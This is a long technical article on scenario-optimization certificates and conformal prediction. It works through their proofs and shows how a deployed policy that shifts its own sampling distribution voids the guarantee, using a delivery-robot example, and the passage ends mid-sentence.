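# When a policy changes the distribution its scenario certificate was sampled from

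## What a scenario certificate promises

A scenario certificate is a statistical guarantee for a decision based on sampled data. Suppose an engineer must choose the gains of a controller, or the distance a robot keeps from people, so that the choice satisfies a safety constraint under conditions that vary. The engineer draws N of those conditions at random and picks the best choice that satisfies the constraint in all of them. A theorem then bounds the probability that this choice will violate the constraint under a new condition. The method began in control engineering in the early 2000s and has since spread to power systems, robotics and machine learning. The theorem assumes that new conditions come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Deploying a policy, which is a rule for acting over time, can break that assumption because people and machines react to the policy. Researchers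 disagree about which guarantees still hold when that happens.

### The scenario program

Write x for the decision, a list of d numbers, and δ for the conditions it will meet. The constraint is f(x, δ) ≤ 0. Designers already had two ways of dealing with an unknown δ. Robust optimization demands that the constraint hold for every δ that could occur. Chance-constrained optimization, which goes back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s, tolerates failure with some small probability. Both usually lead to problems that are too hard to compute. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed instead to draw N values of δ independently from a probability distribution P, and to solve

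minimize the cost of x, subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This is the scenario program, and each sampled δᵢ is a scenario. The program has finitely many constraints, so standard software can solve it efficiently if it is convex. For the constraints, convexity means that if two decisions satisfy them in a given scenario, so does every weighted average of the two. The theory does not require convexity in δ, so the constraints can depend on δ in any way, however irregular. The number of scenarios needed does not depend on how many uncertain quantities δ contains, whereas a grid over all their combinations grows exponentially with that number.

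The solution passes in all N scenarios and may still fail in others. Its violation probability measures how often:

V(x) = the probability, under P, of drawing a δ with f(x, δ) > 0.

Accepting a small V can allow a much better solution. Calafiore and Campi construct an extreme case in which x must reach one million to cover conditions that arise one time in a million, but can be zero if the designer ignores those conditions. The same case shows that V measures how often a solution fails but not how badly.

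The solution depends on which scenarios were sampled, so its violation probability is random. A certificate therefore has two parameters. The risk level ε is the failure rate it allows, and the confidence parameter β is the chance that unlucky sampling makes the guarantee false. The guarantee is that, with confidence 1−β over the sampling, the chosen decision fails with probability at most ε in a new situation drawn from P.

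### How many scenarios are enough

The bounds come from counting support constraints, which are sampled constraints whose removal would change the solution. Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program in d variables has at most d of them, however large N is. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) gives the example of finding the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points on a plane. Three numbers describe a strip (its slope, its height and half its width), and three of the points determine it, so removing the other 1,647 would not change it. Those other points are in effect tests that the strip has passed, and a decision that depends on three observations and passes more than 1,600 tests is unlikely to fail often.

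Calafiore and Campi used the count to show that the solution's mean violation probability, over repeated samplings, is at most d/(N+1). A standard inequality then converts this bound into a certificate, which needs N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 scenarios. For a problem with two variables and ε = β = 1%, that is 19,999. Because N grows in proportion to 1/β, near-certainty requires impractically many scenarios. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) brought the method to control problems with a sharper bound, under which β shrinks exponentially as N grows.

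Campi and Garatti then found the best possible bound of this kind. For any convex scenario program with d decision variables and solution x̂,

P(V(x̂) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d−1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i items from N. The right-hand side has a simple reading. It is the chance that N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε produce fewer than d heads. The formula holds with equality for fully supported problems, those that have exactly d support constraints with probability one. The strip is such a problem. The smallest disk around the same points is not, since two points far apart can be enough to fix it, and for the disk the formula errs on the safe side. The theorem also asks that the program have a unique solution, though a fixed rule for breaking ties will do.

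The exact bound requires far fewer scenarios than the earlier results. With ten variables, ε = 1% and β = 0.001%, the 2004 formula requires about 100 million scenarios, the 2006 bound 8,675 and the exact bound 2,942. For the strip, the exact bound gives 99.999% confidence from 1,650 points that the strip holds at least 99% of the probability. The 2006 bound gives a negative confidence value for the same data.

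P does not appear on the right-hand side of the inequality, so the engineer need not know the distribution, estimate it or assume a shape for it. The scenarios can simply be observations from the field. But the theorem requires P to stay the same. Calafiore and Campi point out that P is used both to draw the scenarios and to measure the failure rate. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) describes the source of the samples as an unknown, "time-invariant" distribution. If the scenarios come from a test track and the machine is then used in a city, the certificate still holds for the test track but does not cover the city.

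### A robot and 299 pedestrians

For example, suppose a delivery robot shares a pavement with pedestrians and keeps a clearance x from each of them. A pedestrian strays some distance ξ toward the robot as the two pass, and the robot fails when ξ exceeds x. Wider clearances slow deliveries, so the designers want the smallest x that is safe enough. They watch N pedestrians and set x to the largest ξ they observe.

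That rule is a scenario program with one variable: minimize x subject to ξᵢ − x ≤ 0 for every observed pedestrian. Its only support constraint comes from the pedestrian who strayed furthest. With d = 1 the sum above has a single term, (1−ε)ᴺ, and the formula is exact if ties have probability zero. To check this by hand, let q be the distance that exactly 1% of pedestrians exceed. We don't need to know q or anything else about how people walk. The chosen clearance falls short of q only if every observed pedestrian stayed below q, which for 299 independent pedestrians has probability 0.99²⁹⁹, about 0.0495. So with N = 299 the failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, while with N = 298 the confidence is just under 95%.

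The 95% refers to the sampling. If a hundred teams each watched their own 299 pedestrians, about five would choose a clearance that fails more than 1% of the time, and they couldn't tell from their data. The other teams would mostly do better than promised, because the average failure rate under this rule is 1/300, a third of the certified level. Raising the confidence to 99.999% takes only 1,146 pedestrians, but lowering ε increases the sample size faster, since N grows roughly as 1/ε. The 1% applies to the population as a whole, so if small children make up half a percent of passers-by, the certificate could hold even if the robot fails with every one of them.

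Nuclear engineers have long used the same arithmetic, which they call Wilks' formula, to decide how many runs of a reactor simulation they need. An article from Sandia National Laboratories, *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, attributes its popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, list 59 runs for 95% coverage at 95% confidence and 299 for 99% coverage at the same confidence, the number in the robot example. In their test, where the true 99th percentile was 2.326, taking the largest of 299 runs gave an estimate of 2.874, about 24% too high. An engineer who finds that too conservative can do more runs and use the second-largest value, which takes 93 runs at the 95/95 level, or the third-largest, which takes 124.

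### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for forecasts. The user takes any model that predicts some quantity, sets aside n cases that the model never saw in training, and computes a score for each that measures how far off the model was. The scores are sorted from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the one in position (1−α)(n+1), rounded up. Here α is the error rate the user will accept. For a new case, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score would not exceed the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show that this set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1−α and, when scores do not tie, at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces sets too wide to be informative. On the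 pavement, a model might use each pedestrian's gait to forecast how far they will stray. The score would be the actual stray minus the forecast, and the robot would keep a clearance equal to the forecast plus the threshold.

The two methods developed largely separately. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) made what they describe as the first formal connection between them in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. A conformal threshold is a scenario program with one variable, because it is a single number that must lie above a set of scores. Discarding the r largest of m scores and minimizing the threshold over the rest gives a threshold that a new case exceeds with average probability exactly (r+1)/(m+1). The chance that the failure rate exceeds ε is again the Campi and Garatti sum, taken from i = 0 to r. With r = 0 and m = 299, this procedure is the robot's rule. O'Sullivan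 and colleagues also used a conformal argument to recover the 2004 average, d/(N+1), for fully supported programs.

Both rest on a fact about order statistics, which are values ranked by size. Given 300 values in random order, the last is the largest with probability 1/300, whatever the values are. Calafiore (2026) generalizes this fact in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*. The shared formulas hold when a new observation breaks the constraint if and only if it would have been one of the observations that fix the decision, had it been in the sample. In the robot example, a pedestrian breaches the clearance exactly when that pedestrian would have set a new record. For a single threshold, the failure rate then follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1.

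The usual conformal and scenario guarantees differ, even though they share the same mathematics. Suppose the designers apply the conformal recipe to their 299 observations with α = 1%. The position is 297, so the clearance is the third-largest stray, and the failure rate averages exactly 1% over repeated samplings. But by the beta law, the particular clearance they get has about a 42% chance of failing more than 1% of the time. The scenario rule uses the largest stray to bring that chance below 5%. Conformal methods can also give this stronger guarantee if the user picks a more cautious threshold. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares the high-confidence forms of the two methods for estimating which states a system can reach, and shows that they return identical sets when their settings match. It also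 warns that the user must fix the error rate before looking at the data. Some earlier work set it after counting the violations, which voids the guarantee.

The two promises also require different assumptions about the data. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), the average promise requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The high-confidence promise, which a scenario certificate makes, requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution.

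## Where the proof needs independent sampling, and how it is lost

The proof of the robot's certificate has five lines, which rely on different assumptions about the data. Going through them shows which assumption fails when pedestrians react to the robot and which ones still hold.

### The proof with one variable

The calculation for 299 pedestrians works for any N and ε. The clearance x̂ is the largest of the observed strays ξ₁ to ξ_N, so if strays vary continuously, V(x̂) exceeds ε with probability (1−ε)ᴺ.

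1. Let q be the smallest distance that a new pedestrian exceeds with probability ε. The distribution of new pedestrians determines q.
2. V(x̂) exceeds ε exactly when x̂ is below q, because smaller clearances fail more often. This line needs no assumption about sampling.
3. x̂ is below q exactly when every observed ξᵢ is below q. This is what it means to be the largest.
4. The probability that every ξᵢ is below q is the product of N separate probabilities. This line needs independence.
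5. Each of those probabilities is 1−ε. This line needs identical distribution, and the distribution must be the one that defined q in line 1.

So the observed pedestrians and the future pedestrian must all come from the same distribution. Suppose the designers watch a quiet street where only 0.1% of people stray further than q, and then use the robot on a busy one where 1% do. The product in line 4 becomes 0.999²⁹⁹, so the chance that the clearance fails more than 1% of the time is about 74%, rather than the certificate's 5%.

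### The proof with d variables

Campi and Garatti extend this argument to d variables by splitting the scenarios into those that determine the solution and those that test it. In a fully supported problem with m sampled scenarios, where m is at least d, exactly d scenarios determine the solution, and there are C(m, d) ways to choose them. Apart from cases of probability zero, the first d scenarios determine the solution if and only if the solution computed from them alone satisfies the constraints from all the others.

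Let α be the violation probability of that solution. The other m−d scenarios all pass with probability (1−α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. For this step they must be independent of the first d and of one another, and they must come from the same distribution that defines α. Since α varies with the first d draws, the next step averages over its distribution, F. Relabeling independent, identically distributed scenarios changes no probabilities, so all C(m, d) possibilities are equally likely. Their probabilities add up to one:

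C(m, d) ∫ (1−α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1, for every m ≥ d, with α running from 0 to 1.

Only F(α) = αᵈ satisfies all of these equations. P drops out at this step because F is the same for every fully supported problem. Setting m = N and integrating only over values of α above ε gives the binomial sum. For the robot, F(α) = α, so after one pedestrian the failure rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The remaining pedestrians make high values unlikely.

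Problems with fewer than d support constraints need extra steps in the proof. Campi and Garatti expand the solution into a ball that touches d constraints. Where the geometry is degenerate, they first shift the constraints by small random amounts. The ball violates constraints at least as often as its center does, so the equality becomes an upper bound. These steps require no further assumptions about the original scenarios.

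### Three kinds of dependence

An engineer who worries that "the data and the decision are not independent" could mean any of three things, with very different consequences.

In every scenario program, the decision depends on the samples. The theorem allows for this, but the guarantee is weaker than for a decision fixed before sampling. A fixed decision that fails more than 1% of the time would pass 2,942 independent scenarios with probability less than 1.5 × 10⁻¹³. If the optimizer instead chooses ten variables to pass those scenarios, the probability of getting such a decision can be as high as 10⁻⁵. The terms from i = 1 to d−1 in the binomial sum account for the difference. The bound for the robot's rule has no such terms, so choosing the clearance after seeing the data does not weaken the guarantee.

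Samples can also depend on one another. People who walk in a group stray together, and successive readings from one test drive share the same road, weather and driver. Line 4 of the proof fails for such samples. In the extreme case, all 299 pedestrians stray by the same distance and amount to a single observation. The chance of a clearance that fails more than 1% of the time is then 99%, and observing more pedestrians who stray by that same distance would not lower it. No useful bound can hold under every kind of dependence, so a theorem has to limit the dependence somehow.

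Learning theorists usually handle dependent data by assuming that the data are mixing, which means that observations far apart in time are nearly independent. *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (2024) takes this approach. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (Maurer, 2023) gives a bound for learned functions with very small training error in which slow mixing adds to the required sample size instead of multiplying it. These results do not transfer directly to the convex scenario bound because its proof relies on independence in a different way. Its binomial formula comes from the factor (1−α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ, which is a product of the probabilities of independent events.

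A cruder way around the problem is to discard some of the data. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) outlines the tool, Berbee's coupling lemma. It replaces well-separated blocks of a mixing sequence with independent blocks that have the same distributions and differ from the originals only with small probability. Suppose the engineer keeps every r-th observation, M in all, and solves the scenario program with only those. Let b(r) be the mixing coefficient, which measures how much the past still influences observations r steps later. The kept scenarios then match M independent ones except with probability at most M·b(r). The certificate for M scenarios therefore holds at the same ε, with M·b(r) added to β.

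For example, if the designers keep every tenth of 2,990 pedestrians and b(10) is 0.00001, β rises from 0.0495 to about 0.0525, and the confidence is 94.7%. Dependence of this kind therefore requires more data and slightly lowers the confidence, but it does not change the risk level. However, β can never fall below the added term, which is a problem for engineers who want β near 10⁻⁹, and b(r) is hard to estimate from the data.

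Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, relax line 5 instead. Each scenario comes from its own distribution, as happens in power systems when forecast errors grow with the horizon, and they bound the violation probability under the distribution of the next scenario. Their bounds depend on the Wasserstein distances between the distributions, and reduce to the classical bounds when the distributions are all the same. In this setting, the distributions drift regardless of the decision.

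Neither approach gives an exact binomial formula for dependent scenarios, and there does not seem to be one yet. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox, surveys extensions of convex scenario theory such as multiple chance constraints, structured uncertainty, validation tests and discarded constraints. Applied work still assumes independent draws. For example, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), which designs controllers directly from recorded data, states its guarantee for independent and identically distributed scenarios.

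The remaining possibility is that the deployed distribution depends on the decision. In *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, Geng and Xie (2019) say the first assumption behind most theory of chance constraints is that the distribution "exists and is fixed". Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, still assume that a distribution exists but let it change with the decision. Their response map assigns to each decision x the distribution P_x that arises once x is in use. They write V_x(y) for the probability that decision y fails under P_x.

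Suppose the engineer collected the scenarios while decision x was in force, and the optimizer then chose y. The scenarios certify that V_x(y) is at most ε. Once y replaces x, the failure rate is V_y(y), which the theorem does not bound. The scenarios may still be independent and identically distributed, and the certificate may be true. A statistical test on the scenarios would not detect the problem, because they were all collected before the change. In the one-variable proof, q in line 1 and the observations in line 5 now belong to different distributions.

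### How much a shift can cost

How bad can the failure rate get? One answer follows directly from the definition of total variation distance. Let P be the sampled distribution and Q the deployed one. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. One such event is the set of situations in which a decision x breaks its constraint. The difference for this event can't exceed the largest difference, so

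failure rate of x under Q ≤ failure rate of x under P + TV(P, Q).

The inequality holds for every x at once, including an x̂ chosen using the data, so it can be combined with the certificate without any further statistical argument. With confidence 1−β, the deployed failure rate is at most ε plus the distance between P and the distribution that x̂ creates. If a designer can show that this distance never exceeds ρ, whichever decision the optimizer chooses, the certified rate becomes ε + ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the conformal version. When the calibration data come from the original distribution and the new case comes from one within ρ of it, both the average and the high-confidence coverage guarantees fall by ρ.

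Now let the pedestrians respond. Suppose that people use up part of the room that the robot leaves them, so that a robot with clearance x meets strays of

ξ = ξ₀ + κx.

Here ξ₀ is how far a pedestrian would stray anyway, uniform between 0 and 1 meter, and κ is the strength of the response. The designers watch their 299 pedestrians at x = 0, so they see only ξ₀. The largest of 299 such values averages 299/300, or about 0.997 meters. If the designers use that as the clearance, it fails once in 300 encounters under the sampled distribution, well within the certified 1%.

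If κ is 0.2, everyone strays about 0.199 meters further once the robot keeps its distance. The robot then fails whenever ξ₀ exceeds 0.797, which happens 20.3% of the time. This equals the bound given by the inequality. Shifting a uniform distribution of width one by 0.199 produces a total variation distance of 0.199, and adding the original failure rate of 0.0033 gives 0.203. Since the bound is tight here, no general inequality based on total variation alone could improve on it.

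The 95% confidence no longer holds either. No sample taken at x = 0 can contain a stray of more than one meter, so the rule never picks a clearance above one meter. Every clearance of one meter or less fails at least 20% of the time after deployment, so the chance that the failure rate exceeds 1% is 100%.

More data hardly helps. With N pedestrians and the sample maximum at its mean, the deployed failure rate is

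1 − (1−κ) · N/(N+1) = κ + (1−κ)/(N+1).

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. Watching a hundred times as many pedestrians lowers the true rate only from 20.27% to 20.003%, while the certificate on paper keeps improving as N grows. A clearance of 1.24 meters would bring the true rate back under 1%, but the designers can't work that out from their observations because they made all of them at x = 0, where κ has no effect.

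The inequality does not account for the direction of the shift. If κ were −0.2, so that people stepped back from a cautious robot, the true failure rate would be zero, but the distance would still be 0.199 and the bound 20.3%. The inequality also gives a tight bound only when the response is small. With a 1% certificate, it guarantees a deployed rate under 2% only if the distance is at most 1%, which requires a κ of about 0.01. Total variation can also reach its maximum of one when every outcome moves only slightly, if the old and new outcomes never coincide. The Wasserstein distance avoids this last problem by measuring how far the outcomes move.

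### Three ways to meet a different distribution

A system can meet a distribution other than the sampled one for at least three reasons.

| Case | Sampled distribution | Distribution in use | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative shift | The environment under an earlier policy, or under none | The environment under the new policy | People and machines reacted to the deployment |
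| Exploited world model | The output of a simulator | The real environment | The optimizer chose a policy where the simulator is wrong |
| Adversarial cases | Ordinary use, or the output of a test generator | Whatever an opponent picks, or ordinary use after adversarial testing | Someone searched for failures |

The robot with κ = 0.2 is an example of a performative shift. Zhu and Han's other examples include online marketplaces and ranking systems, where participants adapt to the rules. In a performative shift, the response map describes a real effect that an engineer could in principle measure by deploying a policy and observing what happens. However, the designers want the certificate before they deploy.

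With a world model, the sampled distribution can be wrong for the chosen policy even if the real environment doesn't change. Suppose a simulator predicts pedestrians' movements accurately when a robot moves at walking speed, but underestimates how far they stray when it passes quickly. A designer who fixes a slow policy in advance and tests it in the simulator gets a roughly correct failure rate. An optimizer that looks for the fastest policy with no simulated failures will favor high speeds, where the simulator produces too few failures. The inequality still applies, with the simulator's distribution as P and the real one as Q, but the distance between them must be measured at the chosen policy. That distance can be large even if the simulator is accurate on average over many policies, because the optimizer favors policies whose failures the simulator misses.

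An older proposal was to measure the gap between model and reality and leave a margin for it. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (2019) uses scenario optimization to estimate a bound on the distance between a model's path and the real system's path under the same commands. If the model's path satisfies a safety requirement tightened by that bound, the real path satisfies the original requirement. But the bound comes from environments and commands drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so it has its own scenario certificate with the same weakness. A controller that issues very different commands takes the system outside the distribution on which the designers measured the gap.

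An adversary can do more damage than either of these. A prankster who knows that the clearance is 0.997 meters can make the robot fail every time by stepping 0.999 meters toward it. Any certificate that allows some failures leaves failures for such a person to exploit. The total variation distance between ordinary pedestrians' steps and the prankster's is one, so the inequality only bounds the failure rate at 100%, which is correct but useless to the designers.

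The opposite mismatch arises when testers search for dangerous cases but ordinary users do not. The testers will find failures far more often than users meet them, so the raw failure rate from the tests is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Importance weights can correct for this if the testers know how likely their method was to produce each case.

The cases can overlap. Zhu and Han apply their framework to a guardrail, a classifier that screens prompts to a language model for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the model's safeguards. Attackers see what the guardrail blocks and rewrite their prompts, so the distribution of attacks depends on the guardrail. If the population of attackers responds in a stable way, this is a performative shift, and a response map can describe it. That description fits much less well when a single attacker keeps searching until a prompt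 works.

### Four positions and three questions

Researchers have responded in four main ways, and some of them work on more than one.

- **Sample only what the policy cannot influence.** For the robot this means sampling ξ₀ and writing the response κx into the constraint, which requires knowing κ.
- **Enlarge the certificate to cover a bounded shift.** The designers decide how far the distribution could move and demand safety under every distribution within that range. This leads to what Geng and Xie call ambiguous chance constraints.
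- **Resample under each new policy until the answer stops changing.** The robot goes out with its new clearance, the designers watch again, and they repeat this until they reach a fixed point, where V_x(y) and V_y(y) are the same because x and y are.
- **Rely on worst-case proof or live monitoring instead.** The designers prove that the robot can avoid anyone who moves within stated physical limits, or they have it stop when a person comes too close.

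The choice between these depends largely on three questions: whether anyone can know before the policy is deployed how the environment will respond, whether a certificate obtained from a learned world model still has any validity once an optimizer has searched that model for good policies, and whether tests chosen by an adversary can support any statement about probability.

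## First position: sample only what the policy cannot influence

The engineers who developed the scenario approach used it to design controllers, and they sampled things that no controller can change, such as an unknown coefficient in a machine's equations or an outside disturbance. They put the controller's own effects in the constraint, where the optimizer could compute them for each candidate. By that standard, the designers of the delivery robot should have sampled only the part of each stray that does not depend on the clearance.

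### Moving the response into the constraint

Suppose that outcomes follow a rule ξ = T(x, δ₀). Here δ₀ is exogenous randomness, whose distribution P₀ no decision can influence, and T describes how the decision x acts on the outcome. For the robot, δ₀ is ξ₀ and T(x, ξ₀) = ξ₀ + κx. If the original constraint is g(x, ξ) ≤ 0, the designers replace it with

g(x, T(x, δ₀)) ≤ 0

and draw N values of δ₀. The result is an ordinary scenario program. P₀ is the same before and after deployment, so the sampled and future cases share one distribution, as the proof requires. The theorem also bounds the right quantity. For a fixed x, T(x, δ₀) has the distribution P_x that x creates, so the chance of breaking the new constraint equals V_x(x), the failure rate of x once it is in use.

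In the robot example, the constraint ξ ≤ x becomes ξ₀ ≤ (1−κ)x. With κ = 0.2, the smallest clearance that satisfies it for all 299 pedestrians is the largest observed ξ₀ divided by 0.8. If that largest value equals its mean of 299/300, the clearance is about 1.246 meters. After deployment everyone strays about 0.249 meters further, and the robot fails only when ξ₀ exceeds 0.997, which happens 0.33% of the time. The same 299 observations gave a failure rate of 20.3% when the designers left the response out. The 95% confidence also holds again.

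The guarantee does not depend on how strongly people respond. With κ = 0.9, the robot needs a clearance of almost ten meters, but its failure rate is still 0.33%. If κ is 1 or more, people use up all the extra room they get, so no clearance is wide enough. The program then has no solution, so the designers know that their approach cannot work. They also need only one round of sampling, and they can find out that a clearance is unsafe without putting it into service.

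### From uncertain machines to random seeds

Calafiore and Campi presented their 2006 method for control problems in which the constraints are convex in the design and depend on uncertain parameters. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, work through examples that show where the controller's effects go. In one of them, a system's output y follows

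y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + c₁w(t) + c₂w(t−1),

where w is noise that the controller can measure. The controller sends the command u(t) = k₁w(t) + k₂w(t−1), and the designers want the output to vary as little as possible. The choice of k₁ and k₂ changes the output, but nobody samples outputs. The variance has a formula:

[(c₁+bk₁)² + (c₂+bk₂)² + 2a(c₁+bk₁)(c₂+bk₂)] / (1−a²).

The designers sample 5,206 combinations of a, b, c₁ and c₂, and pick the k₁ and k₂ that minimize the largest variance across them. The resulting controller keeps the variance below 1.16 for all but at most 1% of the possible systems, with β = 10⁻¹⁰. The designers chose the sampling distribution themselves, so the 1% is a share of the systems they consider possible, not how often the controller will fail in operation.

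Feedback makes the separation harder. In another example from Campi and colleagues, the output is the known effect of the controller's commands plus a disturbance d, and the controller reacts to the output. Outputs recorded under one controller therefore contain the effects of its earlier commands, but the disturbance does not. They rewrite the controller as a filter Q applied to the disturbance, so the commands are u = Qd and the output is y = (1+GQ)d, where G is the known response of the machine. Both are linear in the coefficients of Q, which keeps the problem convex. With 1,042 sampled disturbances and ε = 5%, the certificate covers both the size of the output and a limit on the commands. Tightening that limit from 2 to 0.2 raised the worst total squared output in the sample from 0.75 to 90.94.

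In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) apply a version of this construction to reinforcement learning, where an agent acts over many steps in a simulated world and its actions have random consequences. An ordinary simulator generates new random numbers at every step, but they require one that takes the numbers as inputs. The next state is then g(s, a, p), a fixed function of the state s, the action a and a number p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They draw all the numbers before the policy search begins and reuse them for every policy, so the policy affects which states the agent visits but not the numbers. A scenario consists of a starting state and a list of these numbers, which together determine everything that happens under a given policy.

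PEGASUS maximizes the average reward over the scenarios, whereas a scenario program satisfies a constraint in all of them. It also gives a different kind of guarantee, that with enough scenarios the estimated value is close to the true one for every policy in the class at once. With two actions, the number of scenarios needed depends on the complexity of the policy class but not on the number of states. In the main experiment, a simulated cyclist had to reach a goal one kilometer away. Ng and Jordan trained ten policies on 30 scenarios each and tested every policy on 50 rides. No ride was longer than about 1.07 kilometers. The earlier study that supplied the simulator had reported rides of about 7 kilometers, because its policies often took winding paths.

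### What the designers have to know

A rule T exists for any response map. If F_x is the cumulative distribution of outcomes under decision x, then T(x, p) = F_x⁻¹(p), with p uniform between 0 and 1, reproduces every P_x exactly. But anyone who could write this rule down would already know every P_x and could calculate the failure rates directly. The rewriting is therefore useful when the designers know how the decision acts on the outcome but do not know how everything else varies. This describes an aircraft in gusty wind fairly well, since engineers have good equations for the aircraft and only samples of the wind, but it describes pedestrians much less well.

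If the designers believe that κ is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, they choose a clearance of 1.107 meters, which fails 11.4% of the time, and more observations of ξ₀ would not reveal the error. If the response differs from person to person, each pedestrian's κ becomes part of the scenario. The program stays linear, so 299 pairs of ξ₀ and κ would be enough. But the designers can learn only a pedestrian's ξ₀ by watching that person pass a robot with no clearance. To learn κ as well, they would have to see how the same person reacts to a different clearance, or find some way to estimate the response before deployment.

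A simulator can replace a formula for T if it is accurate for policies that nobody has tried. If the simulator is learned from data, there is also a risk that the optimizer will exploit its errors. A physical test rig is not a ready substitute. Ng and Jordan point out that a real system that can be reset to any state does not readily provide their function g, because the random disturbances will differ on the next run.

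For the same reason, outcomes recorded under another policy do not qualify as scenarios. Campi, Carè and Garatti write in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach* that many control scientists see the theory as a way to choose the sample size in randomized control design. Parameters drawn by a computer are exogenous by construction, but field data may not be. Suppose that the designers watch 299 pedestrians pass a robot that already keeps half a meter away. With κ = 0.2, the largest recorded stray averages 1.097 meters. If the designers use it directly as the clearance, the clearance fails 12.3% of the time. If they mistake the recorded strays for values of ξ₀ and put them in the rewritten constraint, they get 1.371 meters, which is wider than necessary. To get the right answer, they must first subtract the 0.1 meters of stray that the old clearance caused, which requires knowing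 κ.

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* performs this kind of subtraction with an imperfect T. A predictor is built from recorded trajectories, and the scenarios are its past one-step-ahead errors, measured output minus prediction. For every plan it considers, the controller adds sampled errors to the predicted output and requires the result to stay within limits. In a simulation of a Boeing 747 flying at the edge of its limits, the paper reports 82 violations in 200 steps for the standard controller and none for the scenario version.

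However, the errors are only partly exogenous. Besides disturbances and sensor noise, they contain a residual from noise in the recorded trajectories, and this residual depends on the plan. In a second simulation, with two connected water tanks, the predictor is linear but the tanks are not, so the errors also change with the controller's target water level. There, the scenario version cut violations from 397 to 40. The theorem assumes that the errors are stationary, and it certifies the plan only against the stored errors. It does not apply to the variant that keeps replacing old errors with new ones. The 747 simulation also used 50 scenarios, while the theorem requires 19,497 for ε = 10% and β = 10⁻⁶. These results are good evidence that sampling prediction errors helps, but the certificate does not cover them.

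What counts as exogenous can also change over time. If parents with small children start avoiding a street because it is full of robots, the distribution of ξ₀ depends on the policy. The designers would then have to include people's choice of street in T, or accept that P₀ no longer describes the people the robot meets.

### When the rewritten problem is not convex

Moving the response into the constraint can destroy the convexity that the binomial formula relies on. Take a system y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + d(t) with the simple feedback rule u(t) = k·y(t). After two steps,

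y(2) = (a+k)²·y(0) + (a+k)·d(0) + d(1),

so k enters as a square, and after ten steps it enters as a tenth power. The filter Q avoids this problem in linear systems, but a nonlinear simulator usually offers no such reformulation.

Convexity also depends on which rule T the designers use, since many rules produce the same outcome distributions. Ng and Jordan prove that with a badly chosen rule, any finite set of scenarios can be misleading. In their example, every action wins half the time and loses half the time, but the simulator assigns each action its own complicated set of random numbers that make it lose. However many numbers the designers draw, some action's losing set contains none of them, so that action appears to win every time.

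The robot's designers could make the same mistake. Suppose their simulator computes strays as ξ = frac(ξ₀ + 1000x) + κx, where frac keeps only the digits after the decimal point. For any fixed clearance, the first term is uniform between 0 and 1, exactly as ξ₀ is, so the simulator is correct for every x. But changing x by less than a millimeter can change who strays furthest. In effect, changing x rotates the 299 values around a circle. The optimizer will choose a rotation that puts the widest gap between values at the top of the range, where it makes the clearance look safe. That gap averages 2.1% of the circle, so the robot fails about 2.1% of the time, and the chance that it fails more than 1% of the time is almost 100% instead of 5%.

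Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, provide a bound that remains valid in such cases. The user first solves the problem and then looks for a small subset of the scenarios that gives the same solution. If the subset has k members, with k less than N, then with confidence 1−β the violation probability is at most

ε(k) = 1 − [β / (N·C(N, k))]^(1/(N−k)).

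The proof starts with any k scenarios and the decision they would produce alone. If that decision fails with probability greater than ε(k), it satisfies all the other N−k scenarios with probability at most (1−ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k scenarios, and adding these bounds over all choices and all k below N gives exactly β. The scenarios must be independent and identically distributed, but the constraints and the cost can have any form. The decision need not be optimal, so the bound also covers the output of a heuristic algorithm.

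A simple way to find the subset is to remove scenarios one at a time, solve again, and leave out each one whose removal doesn't change the solution. This requires solving the problem about N more times, which can be slow if the problem is hard. In their control example, a system with uncertain dynamics had to come close to a target in eight steps, using only whole-number commands from −5 to 5. Under an older theory, as many as 511 scenarios could matter, too many to give a useful bound from 1,000 samples. Removing scenarios one at a time left only three, which gives a failure rate of at most 3.9% with β = 10⁻⁶. In 100 repetitions, between three and seven scenarios remained.

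Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, tightened the bound. They add a consistency condition: new scenarios that the decision already satisfies must leave it unchanged, new scenarios that it violates must change it, and the order of the scenarios must not matter. Optimization problems of the kind discussed here meet this condition. The bound is ε(k) = 1−t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

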